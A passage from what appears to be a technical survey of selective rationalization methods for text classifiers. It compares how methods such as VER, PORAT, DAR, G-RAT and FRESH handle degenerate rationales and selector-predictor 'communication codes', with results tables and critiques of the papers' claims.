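The selector keeps the weaker sentence because the predictor's loss on it is lower. If the predictor trained on the stronger sentence, the loss there would drop to 0.29 bits. This is interlocking, but it happens here because the predictor has trained unevenly on the two sentences, whereas Yu and colleagues emphasized the concave shape of the loss.

Liu and colleagues measured how narrowly a selector samples by training RNP on beer appearance, with about 20% of the words selected, and comparing its masks before and after a training step. After about 100 epochs, the masks differed by about 4%, or roughly two words in a review of 256 tokens. By then the rationales had stopped improving. Accuracy kept rising on the training reviews but not on separate reviews, which suggests overfitting. The stable masks alone are weak evidence that the selector samples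 too narrowly, because a selector that had found the right words would also stop changing its choices.

Liu and colleagues also gave RNP's trained predictors the words that human annotators had marked. On hotel reviews, accuracy was sometimes much lower than with the selector's own words. They assume that the annotated words are the most informative, so they conclude that the predictor fits them badly. However, a communication code could produce the same result, since words chosen to signal the label can be more informative than the annotated evidence.

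Liu and colleagues tried to prevent degenerate rationales by training the predictor on random selections, so that it would be trained equally on all parts of the text. They trained it for 300 epochs, froze it, and then trained a selector for another 300. The model didn't work at all. Annotators marked less than a fifth of the words in these reviews as relevant, so a random selection consists mostly of irrelevant text.

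### Swapping words within the review

Their own method, vicinal evaluation rationalization (VER), makes smaller changes. During training, it drops each selected word with probability p and adds the same number of unselected words, drawn at random from the same review. With 20 selected words and p = 0.3, it swaps about six. The predictor therefore trains on many rationales close to the selector's choice.

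VER relies on the best rationale differing from the current one by only a few words, which isn't the case if the selector has settled on the wrong sentence. An average palate review has 128 words, of which annotators marked about 16. If the selector keeps 19 words from the wrong sentence, VER swaps about six of them, and only about one of the new words will come from the marked passage. Still, one relevant word per review may be enough for the predictor to learn something over thousands of reviews.

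The table gives rationale F1 at about 15% sparsity, averaged over five runs. A2I uses adversarial attacks on the predictor to correct it.

| Dataset | RNP | Noise injection | A2I | VER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Beer, palate | 51.2 | 53.3 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Hotel, location | 52.6 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 56.1 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 46.3 | 47.1 | 48.0 |
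| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 38.3 |

VER has the highest F1 on every dataset. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 6.6 points, which is VER's lead over noise injection on palate. VER's largest lead over the best competitor is 4.9 points, on appearance, where the standard deviations are only about 1.5 points. Its 4.1-point lead over A2I on palate is less certain because the standard deviations there exceed 4 points.

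Accuracy on palate rose from 75.0% with RNP to 83.9% with VER. This large a gain suggests that RNP had been relying on a poorer source of information, which is consistent with interlocking. Noise injection raised accuracy almost as much, to 82.4%, but improved F1 by only 2.1 points. It made almost no difference to F1 on hotel reviews. However, these models used small recurrent networks, whereas Storek and colleagues had found the largest benefit with an adjustable BERT.

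Swapping 50% of the selected words worked best on the appearance and aroma datasets, while swapping 30% worked better on the other four. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of relevant words in appearance and aroma reviews, which makes a random word less likely to be useless. With BERT on appearance and about 10% of the words selected, VER scored 47.2, compared with 39.0 for the best earlier method, but VER's standard deviation was 7.9.

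### Freezing one network at a time

In *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat codes, misleading correlations and other poor rationales as a single problem. They argue that in each case the two networks have reached a suboptimal equilibrium because the selector has stopped exploring. They call their remedy PORAT. The journal version of the paper appeared in February 2026.

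They describe training as a game between two agents with a shared reward. The state s is the current rationale, and an action a changes it. The selector chooses actions, while the predictor acts as a critic, estimating the value V(s) of the current state from the prediction loss and the usual penalties. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a, the advantage of that action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

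The selector's gradient weights each action by its advantage, so training favors actions that do better than the current estimate. If every advantage is zero, the gradient is zero and the selector stops changing. Zhao and colleagues think this is likely to happen early because the selector depends entirely on the predictor's feedback, while the predictor fits any rationale it receives, good or bad.

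Every N training steps, PORAT adds three updates to ordinary joint training:

1. Freeze the selector and update the predictor.
2. Freeze the predictor and update the selector.
3. Update both networks together.

All three updates use RNP's loss and penalties. The interval N made little difference in tests with values from 1 to 200.

According to the first of the paper's two theorems, any error in the predictor's estimate makes the selector stop exploring. In the equations, however, an error ε changes the advantage to Q* − V* + ε, where Q* and V* are the true values. This is zero for an action only if ε exactly cancels that action's true advantage, so most errors would not stop the selector.

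The second claim is that extra steps can make the advantage non-zero again. Zhao and colleagues set V to zero during the intervention, which leaves A = Q. But suppose that every action has a value of 5 and V is also 5. Setting V to zero raises every advantage from 0 to 5, but the advantages are still equal, so they favor no action over another. A non-zero advantage therefore does not guarantee that the selector will change its choices, let alone choose better words.

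The two-sentence example shows the same difficulty. Suppose both networks have settled on the weaker sentence, with a loss of 2. While the selector is frozen, the predictor receives only that sentence and stays fitted to it. When the predictor is frozen instead, switching sentences would raise the selector's loss to 10. Freezing the networks in turn therefore cannot break this equilibrium. In real training, the masks are partly random, so the selector occasionally picks other words, and extra updates may help the predictor learn from them.

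Zhao and colleagues added their intervention to AGR, which trains an additional agent to guide the selector, for the original beer reviews, where the ratings of different aspects correlate strongly. For the beer reviews with weaker correlations and the hotel reviews, they added it to DR, the method with a slower predictor. The table compares PORAT's F1 with the best F1 among the other methods, at about 10% sparsity for the original beer reviews and about the annotators' sparsity for the rest.

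| Dataset | Best other method | PORAT |
|---|---|---|
| Original beer, appearance | 65.6 | 68.0 |
| Original beer, aroma | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| Original beer, palate | 55.1 | 63.2 |
| Decorrelated beer, appearance | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Decorrelated beer, aroma | 77.2 | 78.0 |
| Decorrelated beer, palate | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Hotel, location | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Hotel, service | 47.5 | 48.2 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 41.6 | 42.2 |

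The largest gain, 8.1 points, is on palate in the original reviews. PORAT has the same lead there with 20% of the words selected, but leads by only 1.1 points with 30%. Applying only the predictor's part of the intervention raised F1 at 20% from 53.5 to 58.0, more than half of the full gain.

On five of the six other datasets, PORAT leads by less than one point, and the paper gives no standard deviations for these results. Its lead on decorrelated appearance depends on which DR result is used as the baseline. DR scored 82.0 in Zhao and colleagues' table but 84.5 in the original DR paper, slightly more than PORAT's 84.2.

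The first synthetic test is the familiar one in which the predictor is pre-trained on opening sentences. On palate, PORAT and DR scored nearly the same after 10 epochs of pre-training, but after 20 epochs PORAT scored 67.1 and DR scored 61.0. This is good evidence that the intervention helps with a badly trained predictor. The test doesn't train the selector to encode the label in its choice of words, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as a test of degeneration.

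The second test uses Spurious-Motif, a collection of artificial graphs in which a misleading part correlates with the label to a chosen degree. Averaged over nine levels of correlation, the original model scored 28.5 and the model with PORAT scored 29.7. The standard deviations are around 2 points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Neither test supports the claim that PORAT deals with communication codes.

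### Evolving a selector

GenSPP explores more broadly because the selector can change without following a gradient. GenSPP searches for the selector with the smallest penalty for length and fragmentation, among those that let a new predictor classify almost as well as a model trained on full texts.

To rank selectors, Ruggeri and Signorelli use the geometric mean √((1 − Ω)(1 − L)), where Ω is the penalty, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and L is the prediction loss, capped at 1. A selector with L = 0 and Ω = 1 scores 0, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5. Adding the loss and the penalty would make the two selectors look equally good. (The printed formula gives the highest fitness to selectors that miss the accuracy threshold, presumably by mistake.)

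The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Create 50 selectors with random weights, and train a new predictor for each one for three epochs.
2. Choose pairs of selectors, favoring those with higher fitness, and exchange part of their weights to make new selectors.
3. Add a little random noise to the new selectors' weights, and train a new predictor for each.
4. Keep the 25 fittest selectors, old or new, and draw another 25 at random, again favoring the fitter ones.
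5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 generations.

GenSPP trains about 5,000 predictors in one run, so it is slow even with only about 4,300 trainable weights and texts of at most 30 tokens. Ruggeri and Signorelli suggest training the predictors in parallel, but searching over the millions of weights in a model like BERT would be much harder.

The GenSPP paper does not test the method on the beer and hotel reviews, citing overlap between the training and test data, small annotated sets and the use of a single annotator per text.

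GenSPP's lead on the social media posts also depends partly on how much text the other models selected. Annotators marked about 12% of the words on average. GenSPP selected 6.5%, while the others selected about 25%. When Ruggeri and Signorelli lowered the selection target for the strongest competitor, Hu and Yu's model, it selected 13% and its rationale F1 rose to 40.4. That cut GenSPP's lead from 6.5 points to 2.2, less than the competitor's standard deviation of 3.3.

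### When a code is the best solution

Exploration can help when better words would lower the loss but the selector never tries them. But a perfect code has the lowest possible prediction loss, so searching more thoroughly may only make the model more likely to find one.

A lemma in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that one-feature codes like the first-word code also work with more than two classes, if the full input determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes. If the penalty grows with the number of selected features, such a code scores better on the training objective than selecting more features does.

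GenSPP's goal is also to select as little as possible without losing accuracy. Training a new predictor for each selector prevents interlocking, but the new predictor can still learn a code. PORAT keeps RNP's loss, so a perfect code remains an optimum.

Replacing words changes the loss, which gives noise injection and VER some protection. With p = 0.3, VER moves the single word of the first-word code 30% of the time, and the loss rises from zero to about 0.3 bits. But if the selector keeps the first fifth of a 100-word review for one label and the last fifth for the other, VER moves only about six of the 20 words. The other 14 still show which end the selector chose, so the code works almost perfectly. Noise injection doesn't move words, so it doesn't affect this code.

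Forcing the selector to try more words also does not prevent the false correlations described in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, because the selector can still base each choice on the label it infers from the full text.

GenSPP's results on artificial strings suggest that an evolutionary search finds selections of this kind. Each string has 20 characters and contains one of three patterns, "aba", "baa" or "abc", which determines its class. Ruggeri and Signorelli mixed in fragments of the other patterns so that a model would need all three characters to identify the class. GenSPP had the highest rationale F1, 76.0 against 65.7 for the next best model, and its classification F1 was 99.0. Yet it selected only 2.3 characters per string on average. If the strings work as intended, those characters were often too few to determine the class, and the predictor must have inferred it partly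 from which characters the selector kept.

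## Guidance from a model that reads the whole text

A communication code works only if the predictor learns what each signal means. A classifier trained on whole reviews does not learn such a code, because no selector has altered its training texts. Yu and colleagues' introspective selector used such a full-input model, but only to supply a predicted label, which made codes easier to form. Later methods use the full-input model to check or steer the selection, and some use it in place of joint training.

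### Matching predictions and features

Huang and colleagues start from the idea that a classifier should respond similarly to "great movie" and "this is a great movie". Their method, DMR, first trains a teacher classifier on full texts, then adds two losses to the predictor's training.

The output-matching loss compares the predictor's probabilities for the rationale Z with the teacher's probabilities P_t for the full text X:

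L_om = −Σ_y P_t(y|X) · log P̂(y|Z)

The feature-matching loss concerns the predictor's internal features, the numbers from which its last layer computes the prediction. The predictor processes a batch of full texts and the rationales selected from them, and the loss compares the two sets of features:

L_fm = ‖E_X − E_Z‖ + Σ_k ‖C_k,X − C_k,Z‖, for k from 2 to 5

E is the average of each feature over the batch, and C_k is its k-th central moment. C₂, for example, is the variance.

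Output matching penalizes a code that carries only the label. Suppose the teacher gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for half of the positive reviews and 0.65 for the other half, and the selector picks only a full stop from each. The predictor's best answer is then 0.8 for all of them, which raises the loss by about 0.11 bits compared with matching the teacher exactly. Feature matching penalizes rationales whose features are distributed differently from those of full texts. If the only rationales are two punctuation marks, their features take just two values, which can match the mean and variance of the full-text features but usually not the higher moments.

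A richer code, such as one with a separate mark for each level of confidence, could satisfy both losses. Feature matching also compares whole batches, so it doesn't require a rationale to resemble the review it came from. Neither loss trains the selector, which still minimizes only the label loss and the length penalties. The predictor can therefore reduce both losses by changing how it responds to the marks, while the selector keeps choosing them. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* similarly objects that aligning two predictors' outputs doesn't necessarily align their inputs.

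The losses did help in practice. Huang and colleagues removed them one after the other on the three beer aspects at four selection lengths. Averaged over the 12 settings, rationale F1 was 54.5 with both losses, 51.0 without feature matching and 47.7 without either. DMR is built on CAR, so 47.7 is roughly what CAR's competition achieves alone.

They also report that predictions from the rationales were almost as good as those from full texts. On appearance, classification F1 was 90.3 for rationales and 91.7 for full texts. But DMR's selector needs a label as input, and it uses the teacher's prediction when the true label is unavailable. A rationale chosen to support the teacher's label can easily lead another classifier to the same label, so this result is weak evidence of the quality of the selected words.

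### Steering the selector with word weights

Hu and Yu apply guidance to the selector itself. Their method, G-RAT, adds a guidance module that reads the whole text, gives each token a weight and predicts the label from the weighted tokens:

1. An encoder produces a vector for each token, Ĥ = h(X) + e(X), where e(X) is the ordinary word embedding.
2. The weights are α = softmax(ĤW₁ + ε), where W₁ is a learned layer and ε is random noise.
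3. The module predicts the label from the vectors multiplied by their weights.

Each weight becomes a target for the selector, min(α_i / ᾱ, 1), where ᾱ is the average weight. In a 100-token review the average is 0.01, so a token with a weight of 0.03 gets a target of 1 and a token with 0.004 gets 0.4. The loss L_guide is the cross-entropy between the selector's output and these targets. A second loss, L_match, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictor's output for the rationale and the guidance module's output for the full text. The combined term is

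τ · λ_guide · L_guide + (1 − τ) · λ_match · L_match,

where τ falls from 1 to 0 during training. Early on, the selector imitates the word weights, and later the predictions have to agree.

The guidance module trains in alternation with the other two networks, but only on its own label loss, so its training doesn't reward adapting to any code they share. Hu and Yu add noise to disturb masks that encode the label by position. This probably works less directly than they suggest, because a selector trained on randomly varying targets learns their average. The noise therefore blurs the targets without making the mask itself random.

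As in A2R, a high weight doesn't prove that the token itself is evidence, because the token's vector already contains information from the rest of the review. The guidance also fades, leaving only L_match by the end of training, and a code that transmits the guidance module's prediction satisfies L_match. G-RAT therefore protects against such codes mostly by keeping the selector away from them early in training.

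The guidance is still useful, since removing L_guide lowered rationale F1 on all six beer and hotel datasets, by 2.6 to 11.3 points, compared with 0.8 to 7.4 for removing L_match. In Hu and Yu's harsh test, which plants a code in a selector that already picks few words, G-RAT held out much longer than RNP or FR. To keep the test fair, Hu and Yu started the guidance module's encoder from the same misled weights.

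| Threshold for the planted signal | F1, aroma | F1, palate | Accuracy, palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 74.7 | 62.1 | 82.2 |
| 60% | 74.1 | 61.5 | 87.5 |
| 65% | 73.6 | 59.6 | 83.7 |
| 70% | 71.9 | 50.4 | 83.9 |
| 75% | 58.5 | 1.1 | 82.6 |
| 80% | 5.8 | 0.2 | 86.9 |

On palate, FR had already collapsed at 60%. G-RAT collapses at 75%, and again the collapse doesn't show in the accuracy, which is higher at 80%, where the rationale is worthless, than at 55%.

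### A frozen classifier that must also get the label right

DAR (discriminatively aligned rationalization), the method in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, grew out of an experiment on RNP's predictors. After training on hotel reviews, the predictors for cleanliness and service classified rationales accurately but did poorly on full reviews. The cleanliness predictor called every full review negative, and the service predictor recognized only 1% of the positive ones.

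A code would explain this, because if a hyphen in the rationale means "negative", a full review containing a hyphen looks negative too. But a predictor trained on about a tenth of the words may also behave strangely when it first receives all of them, even if it has learned no code.

DAR trains a classifier on full texts, freezes it, and then uses it as a second reader of every rationale. With P̂ for the ordinary predictor and P̂_t for the frozen classifier, the loss is

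−E[log P̂(Y|Z)] − E[log P̂_t(Y|Z)] + Ω(M).

The first term trains the selector and the ordinary predictor together. The second term trains only the selector, because the classifier is frozen. After training, the ordinary predictor makes the predictions.

Suppose the selector signals "positive" with a comma and "negative" with a full stop. The ordinary predictor soon learns this code, and the first term of DAR's loss falls to zero. The frozen classifier was trained on reviews in which both marks are about equally common in either class. If it gives each class a probability of 50% whichever mark it sees, the second term stays at one bit. Suppose also that selecting a phrase of real praise or criticism gives a loss of 0.2 bits with either classifier, or 0.4 in total. RNP's loss is then lower for the code (0 bits, against 0.2 for the phrase), but DAR's is lower for the phrase (0.4 bits, against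 1 for the code). Further joint training doesn't change this, because the frozen classifier can't learn the code.

The argument covers rationales made up entirely of uninformative words, but, as with the complement predictor, the selector could still include real praise or criticism and add a punctuation mark that signals the label to the predictor. DAR therefore puts evidence into the rationale without ensuring that the predictor uses it.

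The paper's theorem is the stronger claim that, when all the losses reach their optimum, the ordinary predictor gives the same output for the rationale and the full text. The proof establishes this for the frozen classifier, but none of the losses involves the ordinary predictor's output on a full text, so they don't constrain that output. In the experiments, the ordinary predictor classified full texts well in most cases, which is better evidence than the theorem.

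The table gives rationale F1 when the models select about as many words as the annotators marked. The RNP scores are for Hu and Yu's version. The DMR scores come from later re-runs for beer and from the original DMR paper for hotels.

| Dataset | RNP | FR | DMR | G-RAT | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 70.3 | 82.8 | 70.7 | 84.0 | 79.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 58.8 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
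| Beer, palate | 50.6 | 67.0 | 52.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |
| Hotel, location | 44.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Hotel, service | 37.5 | 44.8 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 30.5 | 38.7 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 39.5 |

G-RAT and DAR clearly beat RNP and DMR. Over the six datasets, G-RAT averages 61.5 and DAR 60.8, but FR, which shares an encoder and has no full-text classifier, averages 60.6. On these reviews, guidance from the full text improves rationales about as much as sharing an encoder does.

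DAR makes a much larger difference with BERT. On appearance, RNP had an accuracy of 92.1% and a rationale F1 of 20.5, not far above the 17 that a random selection of the same size would score. DAR raised F1 to 72.8, while accuracy fell only slightly, to 89.9%. One would expect this if the frozen classifier had blocked a code.

The planted-code test is less favorable to DAR. As the threshold rose from 60% to 75% on palate, DAR's F1 fell from 55.7 to 49.7, compared with 66.6 from a normal start. At the highest threshold, its score was far above RNP's but slightly below FR's. If a frozen classifier made codes useless, training should have removed the planted one completely. Perhaps the selector kept using the first token as a code while adding enough real opinion to keep the frozen classifier's loss low. The paper doesn't report how often the selector still chose the first token in each class.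 When the predictor was instead pre-trained on opening sentences, DAR's F1 on palate stayed at about 60 regardless of how long pre-training lasted.

### Can a full-text classifier assess a fragment?

The frozen classifier in DAR has never been trained on fragments, so nothing in its training makes it output 50% for a lone comma. It might give 80% for one punctuation mark and 30% for another, and a selector could learn to exploit the difference. This would be the reverse of the usual code, because the selector would be adapting to fixed quirks of the classifier.

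The DAR paper raises the same problem with methods that explain an existing classifier. It argues that these methods usually predict poorly from their explanations because the classifier was trained on full inputs but receives only parts of them. This criticism also applies partly to DAR. Its final predictions come from a predictor trained on rationales, but its selector still learns from how the frozen classifier responds to partial inputs.

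In *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) show how much the answer depends on the classifier. They work with microscope slides of tissue, cut into many small tiles. They train a selector to choose tiles so that a frozen slide classifier gives the correct class a high probability from the selected tiles and a low one from the rest. They then reveal the tiles in order of their scores and count how many the classifier needs to reach 90% confidence in the correct class.

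For one transformer-based classifier, the selector needed 32% to 56% fewer tiles than a ranking derived from the classifier itself. It offered little improvement for simple attention-based classifiers, whose own rankings already needed close to the minimum number of tiles. With classifiers that make hard selections internally, the added selector could conflict with the built-in one and increase the number of tiles needed. Accuracy on whole slides didn't predict these differences, so a model that performs well on full inputs may not respond sensibly to short selections.

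However, when Jung and colleagues trained the classifier jointly with the selector, its AUC (a measure of how well it separates the classes) fell by more than 15 points within two epochs, which is a strong reason to keep the classifier frozen.

DAR's rationale F1 on beer reviews is indirect evidence that the frozen classifier's responses to fragments were informative. If those responses had been mostly accidental, the selected words probably would not have matched the annotations so well. A direct test would give the classifier fragments that no selector had tuned to it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* includes such a test, using random fragments.

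### Misleading cues in the guiding model

A full-text classifier also learns any misleading correlation in its data. One trained to predict a beer's smell score will learn to use praise for the taste, and DAR's selector can then choose the sentence about taste because the classifier can predict the score from it. Likewise, a classifier trained on the film reviews to which Chang and colleagues added punctuation marks would learn to use the marks, and freezing it would preserve the mistake.

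A frozen classifier limits the damage. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, the smell sentence predicts the smell label better than the taste sentence does, so an accurate classifier still has a lower loss on the smell sentence. With a frozen classifier, a misleading cue is only as predictive as it is in the data, whereas a selector and predictor trained together can form a code that makes an uninformative comma a perfect signal. When the two sentences are equally predictive, the classifier's loss does not favor the right one.

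Neither Hu and Yu nor the DAR paper tested this. Both used the beer subsets with weaker correlations between aspects. Huang and colleagues compared DMR with the 2020 method of Chang and colleagues, which targets misleading correlations. DMR had the higher F1 in eight of nine settings, but Huang and colleagues couldn't obtain the training data used in the 2020 paper and prepared their own, so DMR may have had an easier task.

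### Copying a smaller selection from a larger model

*Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) presents REKD, a method in which a select-then-predict model teaches smaller models of the same design. The teacher's selector reads the whole input, but its predictor receives only the rationale. The students need this help because learning selection and prediction together is harder for smaller networks.

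After the teacher's training, each student learns from its own label loss and from the teacher's outputs. With the settings that worked best, the loss is

0.3 · L_own + 0.7 · (0.5 · L_selection + τ² · L_prediction).

L_own is the cross-entropy plus a penalty for missing the target length. L_selection is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the teacher's and the student's probabilities of keeping each word or image patch. L_prediction is the equivalent for the predicted classes. The temperature τ falls from 5 to 0.1, so the student first learns to match soft probabilities and later ones close to 0 or 1.

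The experiments use film reviews, with about 10% of tokens selected, and small photographs, with about 15% of patches selected. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Data and student network | Full input | Selected part, no teacher | Selected part, REKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| Film reviews, BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT Small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
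| CIFAR-10, ViT Tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT Small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT Tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

Copying the selections accounts for almost all of the gain. On CIFAR-10, students that copied only the selections reached 96.7% and 93.0%, while those that copied only the predictions reached 70.2% and 65.0%, well below students without a teacher. The label loss of the prediction-only students had less than a third of its usual weight, which may explain part of this drop.

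On film reviews, the students predict better from a tenth of the text than the same networks do from all of it. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher passes on selections with strong predictive patterns. In one of their examples, a review praised a film but criticized a television adaptation, and the criticism confused a student without a teacher. Leaving out such passages could help a small network. But the students would also predict better if the selections encoded the teacher's prediction. A student's selector would learn to reproduce the code, and its predictor would learn to decode it.

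Dai and Goebel acknowledge that select-then-predict models can develop covert communication, but argue that copying a validated teacher limits the student's ability to develop a code. This is plausible if the validation was good, but the student would also copy any code the teacher had learned. Dai and Goebel's experiments measure only accuracy, not agreement with human annotations.

They reject such annotations as an objective standard. If a hospital's name predicts cancer in a biased set of radiology reports, a rationale that contains the name accurately shows what the model learned, and the user can see not to trust it. That answers part of the objection about misleading cues, since exposing a bad cue is a legitimate use of an explanation. It doesn't justify using accuracy at a fixed length as a substitute measure, because the first-word code would get a perfect score. Users can learn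 something about the data from a hospital's name, but not from a full stop chosen as a signal.

### Selection without joint training

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, removed the cooperation between the two networks altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three separate steps:

1. Train a BERT classifier on full texts and score each word, either by the attention the classifier gives it or by the gradient of the classifier's output.
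2. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the single continuous passage with the highest total score.
3. Train a new predictor from scratch on these extracts alone.

In FRESH, the predictor never influences the selection, so the two cannot interlock, and training does not reward the selector for encoding the label in its choice of words. FRESH also avoids the objection about fragments, because the full-text classifier scores words using the whole text and the predictor trains on the kind of short extracts it will later receive. As in RNP, the predictor cannot use the excluded words because it never receives them.

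The table gives the F1 of the predicted labels, not of the selected words, for the best variant of each method. Each range shows the lowest and highest F1 from five runs.

| Dataset | Share kept | Full text | RNP | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 20% | 90 | 74 (47–84) | 81 (80–82) |
| News topics | 20% | 94 | 92 (90–92) | 91 (90–91) |
| Clinical trial results | 10% | 73 | 53 (45–56) | 68 (59–73) |
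| Full film reviews | 30% | 95 | 87 (80–91) | 94 (92–95) |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 68 | 64 (61–65) | 67 (66–67) |

FRESH is more accurate on four of the five tasks and much more stable on the film sentences. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RNP. With BERT, RNP tended to select everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut its selections to the required length at test time. Its predictor could therefore receive extracts unlike those it had trained on.

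They also asked people to predict the label from the extracts, with 100 texts per task and three people per text. With continuous passages from film reviews, people were right for 92% of FRESH's extracts, 88% of RNP's and 84% of randomly chosen ones. The high score for random passages leaves little room to distinguish good selections from mediocre ones. On the questions, people were right for 69% of FRESH's extracts, 57% of RNP's and 65% of random ones, so FRESH's lead over random passages was only four points.

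A drawback of separate training is that if the classifier in step 1 relies on a misleading cue, step 2 selects that cue and the new predictor has to learn from it. Joint training can at least replace a word with a better one when that lowers the loss. FRESH has no such feedback, and Jain and colleagues say that it cannot add or remove words once the rationale is fixed.

FRESH removes the reward for encoding the label in the choice of words, but its selections can still leak the label by accident. The scores come from a classifier that has already processed the entire text, so its attention might fall on different function words in positive and negative reviews. The new predictor would use this pattern if it helped. Jain and colleagues concede that they can't readily say why a rationale was selected or how the predictor uses it.

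### A mask for each text

MaRC, the method in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, trains neither a selector nor a second predictor. It takes a fixed BERT classifier trained on whole film reviews and searches for the best mask for one review at a time. Each word i gets a value λ_i between 0 and 1, which blends the word's vector x_i with the vector b of an empty padding token:

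x̃_i = λ_i · x_i + (1 − λ_i) · b

The search raises the classifier's probability for the chosen class given x̃ and lowers it given the complement, where the mask is reversed. Penalties keep the mask small and smooth. For smoothness, each word's score also affects its neighbors:

λ_j = sigmoid(Σ_i w_i · exp(−(i − j)² / σ_i))

A large σ_i spreads the influence of word i over a longer stretch of text.

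Only one network is involved in training, so two networks cannot develop a shared code. The fragment problem is most serious here, however, because the search can follow the classifier's gradient to any mask that raises its output. According to the paper, such a search can lead to unnatural inputs on which networks behave unpredictably. Image classifiers, for example, can be highly confident about pictures that look like random noise. Smooth masks and added noise are meant to keep the search from reaching such inputs.

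MaRC's rationale F1 of 47.3 was the highest of the methods compared, but selecting every word would score about 48, because annotators marked 31.4% of the words in these reviews. Mean average precision, which measures how well a method ranks the marked words above the others, is more informative. MaRC scored 46.9, compared with about 31 for a random ranking. Its score fell to 42.5 without the smoothness penalty and to 45.0 without noise, so both help.

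The classifier also gave the correct class nearly the same probability when it received only the top-ranked words. Averaged over shares of words from 5% to 95%, the probability was 0.028 lower than for the full review. The search had optimized the masks against this same classifier, so the result doesn't show that another classifier could predict the class as well from these words. With words selected by a competing method based on Shapley values, the probability was on average 0.015 higher than for the full review.

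MaRC explains a classifier that reads the whole text, so it cannot guarantee that the unselected words had no effect on the prediction. It is also slow, taking two to three minutes per review with BERT. Brinner and Zarrieß, who also developed MaRC, address the speed in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) by training a single network that classifies the full text and scores its words in one pass. During training, the network also processes the selected words and their complement, but the resulting losses are used only to improve the word scores, so the network is never trained to classify masked text.

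Brinner and Zarrieß conclude that this completely bypasses both interlocking and selectors that dictate the prediction. The final label comes from the full text, so a code in the mask cannot determine it. Unlike in DAR, though, the classifier isn't frozen. The scores and the classification share an encoder, so training the scores also changes how the network responds to masked text. The model could still learn masks that exploit those responses, which would make the highlighted words misleading even if the label were sound.

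## Correlations that the selector itself creates in clean data

The selector can create a new correlation between a meaningless word and the label, so removing misleading correlations from a dataset doesn't prevent communication codes. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Niu and colleagues, traces degeneration to this effect. Their fix, A2I (attack to inspection and instruction), adds a network that searches each text for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. The predictor then learns to treat those words as uninformative.

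### A predictor trained on random fragments

In the paper's first experiment, on beer aroma, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review. The selector got no reward for correct labels, so its selections were essentially random. They then trained a predictor on these fragments, and it was right on about 95% of the training reviews, almost as often as a classifier trained on full texts. That classifier was right only about 58% of the time when given the same fragments.

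Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain very little sentiment, and that the predictor learned to use meaningless patterns to predict the label. The first conclusion is probably right, although 58% may be a little low because the full-text classifier was not trained on fragments. In Yu and colleagues' 2019 experiments, a predictor trained on a random tenth of each review reached 65.7% on appearance.

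The second conclusion is true only in a limited sense, because the predictor did poorly on validation reviews, which it was not trained on. A tenth of an average aroma review is about 14 words, and hardly any other review has the same words in the same places. A network can therefore memorize each fragment's label without finding any pattern that holds across reviews.

If the selector had been communicating the label through a code, such as keeping full stops mainly from positive reviews, the predictor would have stayed fairly accurate in validation, because the same selector processes those reviews and would tend to follow the same pattern. The large drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the predictor memorized its training examples, and nothing in this selector's training rewarded it for signaling the label. The experiment shows how easily a predictor fits meaningless selections. In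 joint training, the selector learns from such a predictor, and an accidental association can grow into a reliable one.

### How a full stop becomes evidence

Suppose there are 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and every one of them contains a full stop. Finding a full stop in a review then says nothing about the label, so P(positive | full stop) = 0.5. But suppose the selector keeps the full stop in 40 positive reviews and only 10 negative ones. The predictor receives 50 full stops, and 40 of them come with the label "positive":

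P(positive | full stop, g) = 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.8

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work treated the selected words and their labels as samples from P(Y,Z), the distribution in the data, when they are samples from P(Y,Z|g), where g is the particular selector. The full stop is uninformative about the label under P(Y,Z) but informative under P(Y,Z|g).

A small accidental imbalance is enough to start the process. If the selector keeps the full stop in 26 positive and 24 negative reviews, the predictor learns to give "positive" a probability of 52% when it sees the full stop. Selecting the full stop then gives a loss of 0.94 bits in a positive review and 1.06 bits in a negative one, while a word that predicts nothing gives a loss of one bit. Training therefore makes the selector slightly more likely to keep the full stop in positive reviews and to drop it from negative ones. When the split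 reaches 40 to 10, the losses are 0.32 and 2.32 bits, and the selector's gradient is much larger.

In one positive review of a beer's appearance from the paper, annotators marked the description of a murky, honey-colored beer with a low head. RNP selected only a full stop and predicted "positive". Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, so it shows that such selections occur but not how often.

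### When the choice of words adds information

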